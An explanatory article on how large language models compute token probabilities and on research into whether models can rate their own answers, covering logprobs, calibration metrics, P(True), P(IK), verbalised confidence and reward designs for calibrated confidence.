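# Self-reflection in large language models and whether models can assess the probabilities of their own outputs

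## How a language model assigns probabilities to text

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible continuation, but most users never see these probabilities. They can, however, ask the model how sure it is and get an answer such as "I'm about 90% confident". Researchers use "self-reflection" to describe a model rating its own answer, criticising and revising it, or reporting on its own internal state. They disagree about whether any of this amounts to a model assessing itself, and about how closely a model's stated confidence tracks the probabilities it computes.

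### One step of generation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words, to keep the arithmetic short. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates for the next word are "all", "the", "your" and "that".

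The network takes in the tokens, passes them through its layers and puts out one raw score, or logit, for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them, by raising *e* to the power of each score *z* and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

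Here the four powers are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. They add up to about 7.5, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Before the softmax, the operator can divide every logit by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95; at 10 the four words are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27. (So 0.44 and 0.95 can both be "the probability" of the same word, from the same model and the same text, and a reader of such figures needs to know which temperature applies.)

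Then the program picks a token, which most systems do by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin note that always taking the most probable token gives generic and often repetitive text. In the example, a random draw picks "all" 44% of the time and "the" a third of the time. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the textbook gives "the" a probability of 0.77 as the next word. The process repeats until the model produces a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit.

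A language model learns to assign these probabilities during training. In pretraining, the network processes enormous amounts of text and outputs a distribution over the next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that really came next. A pretrained model therefore estimates how text like its training data tends to continue. In post-training, developers use examples of instructions with good responses, and then reinforcement learning or similar methods, to train the model towards replies that people prefer. After this, the probabilities reflect what the training rewarded as well as what is common in text.

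A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes one way to do this, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks each final answer, and training reinforces the attempts with correct answers.

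### From single tokens to whole answers

The probability of a string of tokens follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of each token, given everything before it.

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt. For "all the" after "So long and thanks for", that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

Products of many small numbers soon become unwieldy, so programmers work with the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log probability or logprob. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, 0.80 has about −0.22, 0.50 has about −0.69, and 0.01 has about −4.61. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The two words above have logprobs of −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08, and *e* to the power −1.08 is 0.34 again.

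OpenAI's API guide *Using logprobs* (2023) includes an example in which a model classifies headlines as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. For a headline about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art" with a logprob of −0.028, a probability of 97.23%. The second most likely answer, "Sports", had a logprob of −4.278, a probability of 1.39%.

Length strongly affects these products. A string of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.12, even though every token was likely. A long answer may therefore have a low probability only because it is long, and the formulas for scoring a response differ mainly in how they handle length.

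### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks a model who the first president of the United States was, and it gives the string "George Washington" a probability of 0.49 and the string "Washington" 0.45 (the figures are invented). Both strings name the same man, so together they give that meaning a probability of 0.94. Someone who looks only at the probability of the top string may conclude that the model is unsure of the answer.

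Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, encountered this ambiguity and avoided it by showing the model lettered options, so that each answer was a single token with no paraphrases to share its probability with. When the answer is free text, paraphrases have to be grouped. The method of *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) is to sample several answers to the same question, group two answers together if each entails the other, and add up the probabilities within each group. The result describes the answer distribution, which is the spread of different answers a model would give if asked the same question many times. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, illustrate it with a question about the main city of France, where most of the probability goes to Paris and some goes to Toulouse and Marseille, which a single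 reply naming Paris would not show.

The 0.94 measures how much of the model's probability goes to naming Washington, not the chance that the answer is right. If a mistake is common in the training text, a model can put 0.94 on the mistake. How often answers with such a score are true depends on the world as well as the model, and the only way to find out is to check a good number of answers against known ones. OpenAI's guide gives two examples in which the model received an article on Ada Lovelace and had to write whether it held enough information to answer a given question. The article covered both questions only in part, but the model answered "False" to one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that such a figure measures certainty in the classification but doesn't show whether the classification is correct.

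A model's stated confidence is a separate quantity. If the model writes "I am 95% sure", it generates the "95" like any other text, by sampling from a softmax distribution, and the "95" has its own token probability, which might be 0.3. Nothing in this procedure makes the written number equal to 0.49 or 0.94. It may track those probabilities, but experiments are needed to show how closely.

All four differ in a clinical example from Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. A model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so that meaning has a probability of 0.60. Rewording the prompt without changing the information may change the phrase probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40, which reverses their order but leaves the meaning at 0.60.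 Correcting the model's figures against cases with a known reference might then put the probability that the patient's case is urgent at 0.51. If asked to print a number, the model might print 70%. Dixon chose these figures to illustrate that the model supplies probabilities for words, and that someone else has to establish how well these serve as probabilities for states of the world.

### What the model can still use after writing

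Once the program has drawn "all", it adds that token to the input for the next step, but not the distribution the token came from. The text does not show that "all" had a probability of 0.44 or that "the" was close behind, and it would look the same if the probability of "all" had been 0.99. The text also does not show who wrote each token. In the set-up of Kadavath and colleagues, the models had no way to distinguish tokens they had written from tokens that someone else had supplied.

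The network keeps more than the text. While it processes a token, it computes activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. At each layer, it uses these activations to derive two sets of numbers called keys and values. Later steps use the keys and values to draw on information from that position, and the network stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Krishnamurthy describes generation as a process in which the next internal state depends only on the cache and the newly drawn token, so the probabilities themselves are not passed to the next step. A developer could paste them into the prompt, and the model would then read them as text.

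The network computed the 0.44 probability for "all" from its activations at the word "for", and the keys and values it computed along the way stay in the cache. A later step cannot look up the 0.44, but it may be able to use cached traces of whatever made one continuation likelier than another. Whether models do use such signals of confidence has to be tested by experiment.

A model would normally compute the same cache again from the same text, so it is hard to tell whether a later answer draws on the cache or only on the words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) separated the two using activation steering. While a 64-layer Qwen model processed the first exchange of a conversation, the researchers added a pattern representing a concept to the activations in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the pattern and asked the model about the injection in a second message. The words of the first exchange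 were fixed, so anything the model could detect had to reach it through the cache. The model could detect prior injections, which shows that the cache can carry information about a planted concept to a later answer, but not that it does the same for ordinary probabilities.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score, whether computed from tokens or written out by the model, can be good or bad in two separate ways.

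A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. If the ten answers above formed one bin and a second bin held ten answers at 60% confidence, six of them right, the gaps would be 0.2 and 0, and the error would be 0.1.

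The other respect is ranking, or how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning scores at random gives 0.5 on average.

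Confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or rank them well but be poorly calibrated. A model that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model instead assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its ranking is perfect, but anyone who read 98% as the chance of being right would be badly misled.

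### Three activities called self-reflection

Rating, revising and reporting are different enough that success at one of them is poor evidence for the others.

Kadavath and colleagues define P(True) as the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. They point out that the answer's validity is a fact about the world, even if the model wrote the answer itself. A model could in principle rate an answer from another source in the same way.

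In self-correction, a model criticises its answer and then writes a new one, either unaided or with outside feedback such as the error message from a program that failed to run. Self-correction succeeds if the second answer is better than the first, which could happen even if the model cannot accurately estimate its confidence.

Introspection is the report of an internal state through a process that depends on that state, but researchers differ on how strict the criteria should be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four strict criteria. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must run inside the network, not through the model reading its own earlier output, which any reader could do. Finally, the model must represent the state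 as its own before or while it puts the state into words, though Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for this condition.

There are three competing views on whether language models can assess their own answers. The first is that they can, and that the right question or training brings out this ability. The second is that a model only produces probabilities, and whoever reads them does the assessing. The third is that a model's assessment of its own answer is itself predicted text, because predicting text is neither analysis nor knowledge.

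## The view that models can judge their own answers

The claim that a model can judge its own answers goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who wanted to train honest AI systems. They reasoned that a system can report its confidence honestly only if it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. They looked for this ability in four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training.

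They argue that a model that gives calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" "must know something about what it ...". They add that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model may recognise a mistake that it could not avoid making. Both points require only that the model already contains the relevant information, so they can hold even if its first reply to "are you sure?" is unreliable.

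### Questions with listed answers

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and from four other test sets. The prompt labeled each option with a letter, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on logic questions that are difficult for language models and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. It got worse when the model had to write out its chosen option instead of the letter.

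A model can choose well from a list, though, just by comparing the options. To test whether it could judge each option by itself, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last one with "none of the above". On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this. A probability of 0.9 on option B in the ordinary format may therefore mean only that B looks much better than the other options.

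True-or-false questions worked better. Each multiple-choice question appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, and the model judged whether the answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But these wrong answers came from the people who wrote the tests. A model's own wrong answers are harder for it to catch because it has already given them a fair amount of probability.

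### P(True), step by step

P(True) applies the true-or-false format to the model's own output. A program has the model answer a question, then gives it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and the options "True" and "False". The program then reads the next-token probabilities where the model would write its verdict.

Suppose the returned logprobs are −0.36 for "True" and −1.20 for "False". These correspond to probabilities of 0.698 and 0.301, which add up to 0.999 because other tokens take the small remainder. Dividing by the total gives

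$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{-0.36}}{e^{-0.36} + e^{-1.20}} = \frac{0.698}{0.999} \approx 0.70$$

The division hardly changes the result here, but it matters when the model puts much of its probability on another continuation, such as "Probably". With logprobs of −1.36 and −2.20, the raw probabilities would be only 0.257 and 0.111, but P(True) would still be 0.70 because it depends only on the difference between the two logprobs.

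Kadavath and colleagues tried this on five tasks in which the model writes its own answer: trivia questions, the missing word of a passage, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short Python programs. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be right when their P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall. This gap widened as models grew, which the researchers read as a sign that checking improves faster than answering.

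The P(True) values were poorly calibrated when the researchers used only a fixed, hand-written prompt. Nearly all arithmetic answers got a value above 0.5. Adding twenty worked examples from the same task corrected much of this, but did little to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The model could therefore sort its answers with little help, but needed marked examples to produce usable probabilities.

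Performance improved further when the prompt included several of the model's own answers. The researchers sampled five answers to the same question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model has to judge the answer James Monroe. The list gives the model a rough sample of its own answer distribution, which it could not otherwise look up. This helped a good deal on tasks with short answers and less on mathematics and programming problems, where the answers are long.

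One could also measure how much the sampled answers vary, instead of asking the model whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with 200 samples per question. On the programming task, the measure became less informative as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. Asking the model whether a particular program is correct avoids that problem.

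It is less clear how far P(True) counts as *self*-evaluation, because these models could not distinguish their own tokens from tokens from other sources. Models of each size judged answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. The experiments show that models can assess answers, including, with more difficulty, their own.

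### When a second look helps

Asking a model to check its answer requires another pass through the network, while the first pass has already produced probabilities that a program can use. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether the second pass is worth the extra computation on five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, the program added up the logprobs of the tokens in each option, divided the sum by the option's length, and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. It then computed P(True) for that answer, counting variants such as "TRUE" together with "True".

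The table gives the AUROC of three confidence scores: the probability of the chosen option based on average logprobs, P(True), and the probability of the chosen option based on summed logprobs. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
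| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions P(True) was clearly the best ranking for three of the five models. If Qwen-7B may decline to answer and no more than 10% of the answers it does give may be wrong, the average score lets it answer 0.9% of the questions and P(True) lets it answer 46.3%. The summed score manages 33.4%. It does better than P(True), however, when the model has to answer 80% of the questions, with an error rate of 23.5% against 27.1%. (This comparison is not quite like for like, because the summed score also picks different answers.)

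On TruthfulQA, the summed score beat P(True) for every model. TinyLlama's P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.363, meaning it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A prompt that presented the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Phalod suggests that a model may notice fragile reasoning when it rechecks an answer but miss a fluent falsehood. That is plausible, since a model that has absorbed a misconception will also use it to check the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had already conceded that their analysis did not separate "the truth" from "what humans say". But Phalod points out that the two test sets also differ in other ways. The DeepSeek result is hard to interpret because the model answered only 27.8% of the science questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options. It is a reasoning model, and the test did not let it write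 out its reasoning.

### P(IK), and whether it measures the model or the question

P(True) needs an answer to look at. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, from the question alone, whether they would get it right. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the network, which gives a single probability at the last token of the question, and trained the whole network to predict the labels. (They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped it.)

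The estimates worked very well on new trivia questions. The next table shows how well they worked on other tasks. The first column of results is for a model that learned P(IK) from trivia only, and the second is for one that learned it from every listed task except the school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
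| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK)'s ranking of questions transferred to some new tasks, but its calibration mostly did not. A model trained only on trivia still ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were off. Its Brier score on arithmetic, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.194, and it fell to 0.042 once training included arithmetic. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

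P(IK) also changed with material in the prompt, although training had used bare questions. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On mathematics problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct hint. Hints with faulty reasoning raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it. This is some of the best evidence in the paper for the first view, because a model that had only memorised which topics are easy would not be expected to react this way.

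P(IK) could still be an estimate of how hard a question is in general, since a question about an obscure rodeo is hard for any model that lacks the article. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. The models got mostly the same trivia questions right, so the useful ones for this test were the 650 that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, A's scores for each group would be similar to B's.

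Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was therefore only about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right, and was still below one half.

In a second test, the researchers trained both models to predict A's record, then B's. Model B predicted its own record better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's record equally well, at 0.863. The researchers call the results mixed but encouraging. A stricter reading is that a different model can learn most of what P(IK) captures just as well, and a small remainder is specific to the model itself.

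### Teaching a model to write its confidence

A program has to extract P(True) and P(IK) from the network's outputs, but a person talking to a model sees only text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tried to make the confidence a model states as a number in its answer informative. They argue that token probabilities express uncertainty about wording, and that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to add up all their probabilities.

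Lin and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. For each type of question, they calculated how often GPT-3 was right and trained it to write that figure after its answer. If it solved 44% of the questions of some type, every answer of that type got the label "44%", whether right or wrong. They acknowledge that the labels were crude, since an easy question in a hard category would get a low figure.

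The test measured whether GPT-3's stated confidence still matched its accuracy on two other sets of questions. In one set, each question had several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on this set and 21% on the training questions, so it had to state much higher confidence than it had learned to in order to match its accuracy. The other set covered multiplication and division. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, where lower is better. The trained version of P(True) learned from individual answers marked right or wrong, and the constant is a single figure chosen to fit the training questions.

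| Source of confidence | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| P(True), trained | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 31.1 | 8.5 |

Stated confidence was by far the best method on the first set and the worst on the second. Lin and colleagues give more weight to mean squared error, and by that measure stated confidence roughly matched the constant baseline on multiplication and division (15.5 against 15.3). They describe the model as moderately calibrated on new questions.

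They also considered whether GPT-3 might have learned a set of simple cues, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, they fitted a simple statistical model that saw only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error was clearly higher than that of GPT-3's stated confidence on multiplication and division (17.7 against 12.7), but almost the same on questions with several correct answers (29.7 against 29.0). The paper's main results give different errors for stated confidence, so these figures should only be compared with each other. Simple cues may account for more of the success than the paper's headline claim suggests.

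Another result gives more support to the first view. With 50 examples in its prompt and no training on confidence labels, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the trained version. Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of the possible questions, so Lin and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-3 learned to recognise its errors from them. They take the result as tentative evidence that GPT-3 had already developed features related to its uncertainty during pretraining, and that the examples taught it to express them. The labels could be arbitrary. GPT-3 did very slightly better when the five levels of confidence were called "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" than when they ran from "lowest" to "highest".

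### Rewarding honest numbers

Lin and colleagues used fixed labels because their tools made this easier, but they called reinforcement learning more principled. Reinforcement learning can harm calibration, however. Later in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that assistants trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three test sets. They warned that heavier training might cause distortions that no temperature could remove.

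Reasoning models undergo much heavier training of this kind, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence *q* after its answer and changed the reward to

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

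where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model does best under this rule by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability accurately. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so a model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. The proof does not apply to every way of scoring confidence. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, so a model would do better to give a certain error with zero confidence, which earns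 0.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the confidence the model stated when asked had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, the AUROC 0.69 and the calibration error 0.03. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip that reasoning.

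The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material. Across six other test sets, the calibration error averaged 0.21, which is far from good but better than the untrained model's 0.40 and the 0.46 that ordinary training produced. On these sets, the model was also highly confident in answers that contradicted each other, so its confidence in the different answers to a question could add up to more than 1.

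Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the answers of the ordinarily trained one. On the original task, this separate judge had an AUROC of 0.66, close to that of the model that judged itself. On unfamiliar material it did worse than the self-judging model, at 0.58 against 0.68. The researchers suggest that a model may judge better when it can use the internal representations that produced its answer. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, however, the separate judge ranked answers better than the self-judging model on the trained material, at 0.78 against 0.67.

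Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the starting point for such training. They sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on a large set of mathematics problems. All three models almost always stated one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. The values clustered at the high end even when the answer was wrong.

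Training Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC, because the model mostly shifted probability among the few confidence values it already used. The share of correct answers dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of problems, while the average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

This happens because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. Wang and colleagues show that training pushes a model toward or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model writes "0.95" in 98% of cases where 0.4 would be accurate, it rarely writes "0.4" and so is rarely rewarded for it.

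They therefore added a preparatory stage. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and its own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then learns to write these targets from a sample in which every confidence level appears equally often. It learns its reasoning only from correct responses, so that it does not copy mistakes.

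When reinforcement learning followed this stage, calibration and ranking improved on average across 16 test sets for all five training methods that Wang and colleagues tried. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, the calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, while accuracy rose slightly. The preparatory stage alone roughly halved the original model's calibration error on general questions, to 0.255, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model reported lower confidence, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers to trust.

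## The view that an outside reader does the assessing

On the second view, whoever reads a model's probabilities should rate its answers. The probabilities are measurements, like thermometer readings, and the reader has to interpret them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calls such a reading of an answer's probability "token confidence". Training a model to write better confidence figures makes sense on the first view, where the model should rate its own answers.

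Correa and de Matos (2025) describe their approach in *Entropy-Guided Loop* as metrology, the science of measurement. They point out that most systems throw away the distribution at each step after picking a token, although keeping it adds little overhead. *UQLM* (2025), which introduces a Python package for computing confidence scores, notes that scores based on a single response need no further generation. These scores are also repeatable, since two people who apply the same formula to the same logprobs get the same result.

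The roles of model and reader cannot be fully separated. A program also reads P(True) from token probabilities, but only after the model has processed a question about its answer. Any information in a token probability also comes from the network, not from the reader's formula. The view is more persuasive about the later decisions: which tokens to count, how to combine them, and how low a score has to be before someone checks the answer.

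### Finding the tokens that carry the answer

A developer who uses OpenAI's API sets one parameter to request logprobs and another to choose how many alternative tokens to return at each position. The API then returns the reply with a list of its tokens, the logprob of each, and the most likely alternatives with their logprobs. According to *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026), the limit on alternatives was five in OpenAI's 2023 guide and 20 by April 2026.

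The next step is to find the tokens that contain the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt asks for the blue heart emoji and its name, and the model writes "Here is the blue heart emoji and its name:" before giving them. Based on the logprobs, the whole 14-token response has a probability of 72.19%. The emoji takes up two tokens, with probabilities of 91.35% and 100%, so its probability is about 91%. Much of the difference comes from the opening "Here" (94.72%) and the colon with its line breaks (89.3%), which don't affect whether the emoji is correct.

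Formatting can also make a score too high. *Estimating LLM classification confidence with log probabilities (logprobs)*, a programming tutorial, has a model decide whether a food contains pineapple and return the verdict in a fixed data format. The tokens for the opening bracket, the field name and the punctuation all have a logprob of 0, presumably because the format leaves no choice. The verdict "true" has a logprob of −0.693, a probability of 50%, but averaging the logprobs of all five tokens would give a score of 0.87.

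For this reason, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) leaves out special control tokens with a logprob of exactly zero before averaging. Dropping all punctuation would be riskier. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled responses from individual tokens and found that some tokens, including some punctuation marks, were "forking tokens", where a different choice led to a very different outcome.

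The final answer may be only a few of the hundreds of tokens in a long piece of reasoning. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) compares scores based on the whole response with scores based on the answer tokens alone. In three sets of results, restricting average entropy (a measure of spread, defined below) to the answer tokens raised the AUROC from 56 to 76, from 65 to 71 and from 68 to 78 on a scale of 100. With total entropy instead, the whole response did better in two of the three sets. The answer tokens are therefore a sensible place to start, but the reasoning before them can also carry useful information.

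### Formulas for scoring a response

Suppose someone asks a model on which day a meeting took place, and it replies "It was Tuesday." The four tokens, counting the full stop, have logprobs of −0.05, −0.10, −2.30 and −0.02, or probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.98. (The figures are invented.)

In the table, *n* is the number of tokens, $\ell_t$ is the logprob of token *t*, and $p_t$ is its probability. The two most likely tokens at position *t* have probabilities $p_{t,1}$ and $p_{t,2}$, whether or not the program picked either. The last row uses $q_{t,k}$, the probabilities of the returned alternatives rescaled to sum to 1.

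| Score | Formula | "It was Tuesday." | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\exp\left(\sum_t \ell_t\right)$ | 0.085 | Short answers and labels, where the exact string matters |
| Geometric mean (length-normalised) | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ell_t\right)$ | 0.54 | Comparing responses of different lengths |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ell_t\right)$ | 1.85 | The same comparison; higher means less certain |
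| Lowest token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.10 | Finding one weak point in a reply |
| Average margin over the runner-up | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (p_{t,1}-p_{t,2})$ | needs alternatives | Spotting close calls between two options |
| Entropy at one position | $-\sum_k q_{t,k}\ln q_{t,k}$ | needs alternatives | Spotting positions with many live options |

The four logprobs add up to −2.47, and *e* to that power is 0.085. Dividing −2.47 by four gives about −0.62, and *e* to that power is 0.54, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so it ranks responses in the reverse order.

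The scores differ because they weight "Tuesday" differently. The sequence probability multiplies its 0.10 by the other three probabilities, so it is below 0.10 and would keep falling if the reply went on. The geometric mean spreads the effect of that low probability over all four tokens, and the resulting 0.54 is not close to the probability of any token in the reply. The lowest token probability leaves out the other three tokens. Someone checking this answer should look at "Tuesday", since it has the lowest probability and is the only word that answers the question.

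The ordinary average of the four probabilities would be 0.73. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a single unlikely token affects this average less than it affects a product. In a long response, the geometric mean can also hide an unlikely token. A response with 99 tokens at 0.98 and one at 0.10 has a geometric mean of 0.96, compared with 0.98 if every token were at 0.98. The lowest token probability is still 0.10, and *Functional Entropy* (2026) suggests that one low-confidence token may be a sign of an unreliable response. But a long response is more likely to include an unusual word, so its lowest probability tends to be low even when nothing is wrong.

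OpenAI's guide compares two replies by perplexity. The model's reply on whether artificial intelligence had grown in the last decade had a perplexity of 1.16, and its reply about the technology's future had a perplexity of 1.23. OpenAI takes the lower figure as a sign of greater confidence, but that figure has little to do with the answer to the first question. "Yes" had a logprob of about 0, and nearly all the uncertainty was over words such as "grown", "advancing" and "capabilities".

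### What the alternatives add

The 0.10 for "Tuesday" could have several explanations. The most likely token at that position may have been "on", with a probability of 0.85, as in "It was on Tuesday." In that case, the low figure reflects only the wording. If "Monday" had 0.85 instead, the program drew a much less likely answer, and the reply is probably not the model's usual one. Or "Tuesday" and nine other tokens may have been equally likely, at 0.10 each.

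Margin and entropy separate the even split from the other cases. With ten tokens at 0.10, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one token has 0.85, "Tuesday" 0.10 and a third token 0.05, the margin is 0.75 and the entropy is 0.52. But these figures are the same whether the 0.85 belongs to "on" or to "Monday". Someone has to read the words and understand the question to tell a harmless choice of wording from a competing answer. A second language model could do that, but a formula that uses only the probabilities can't.

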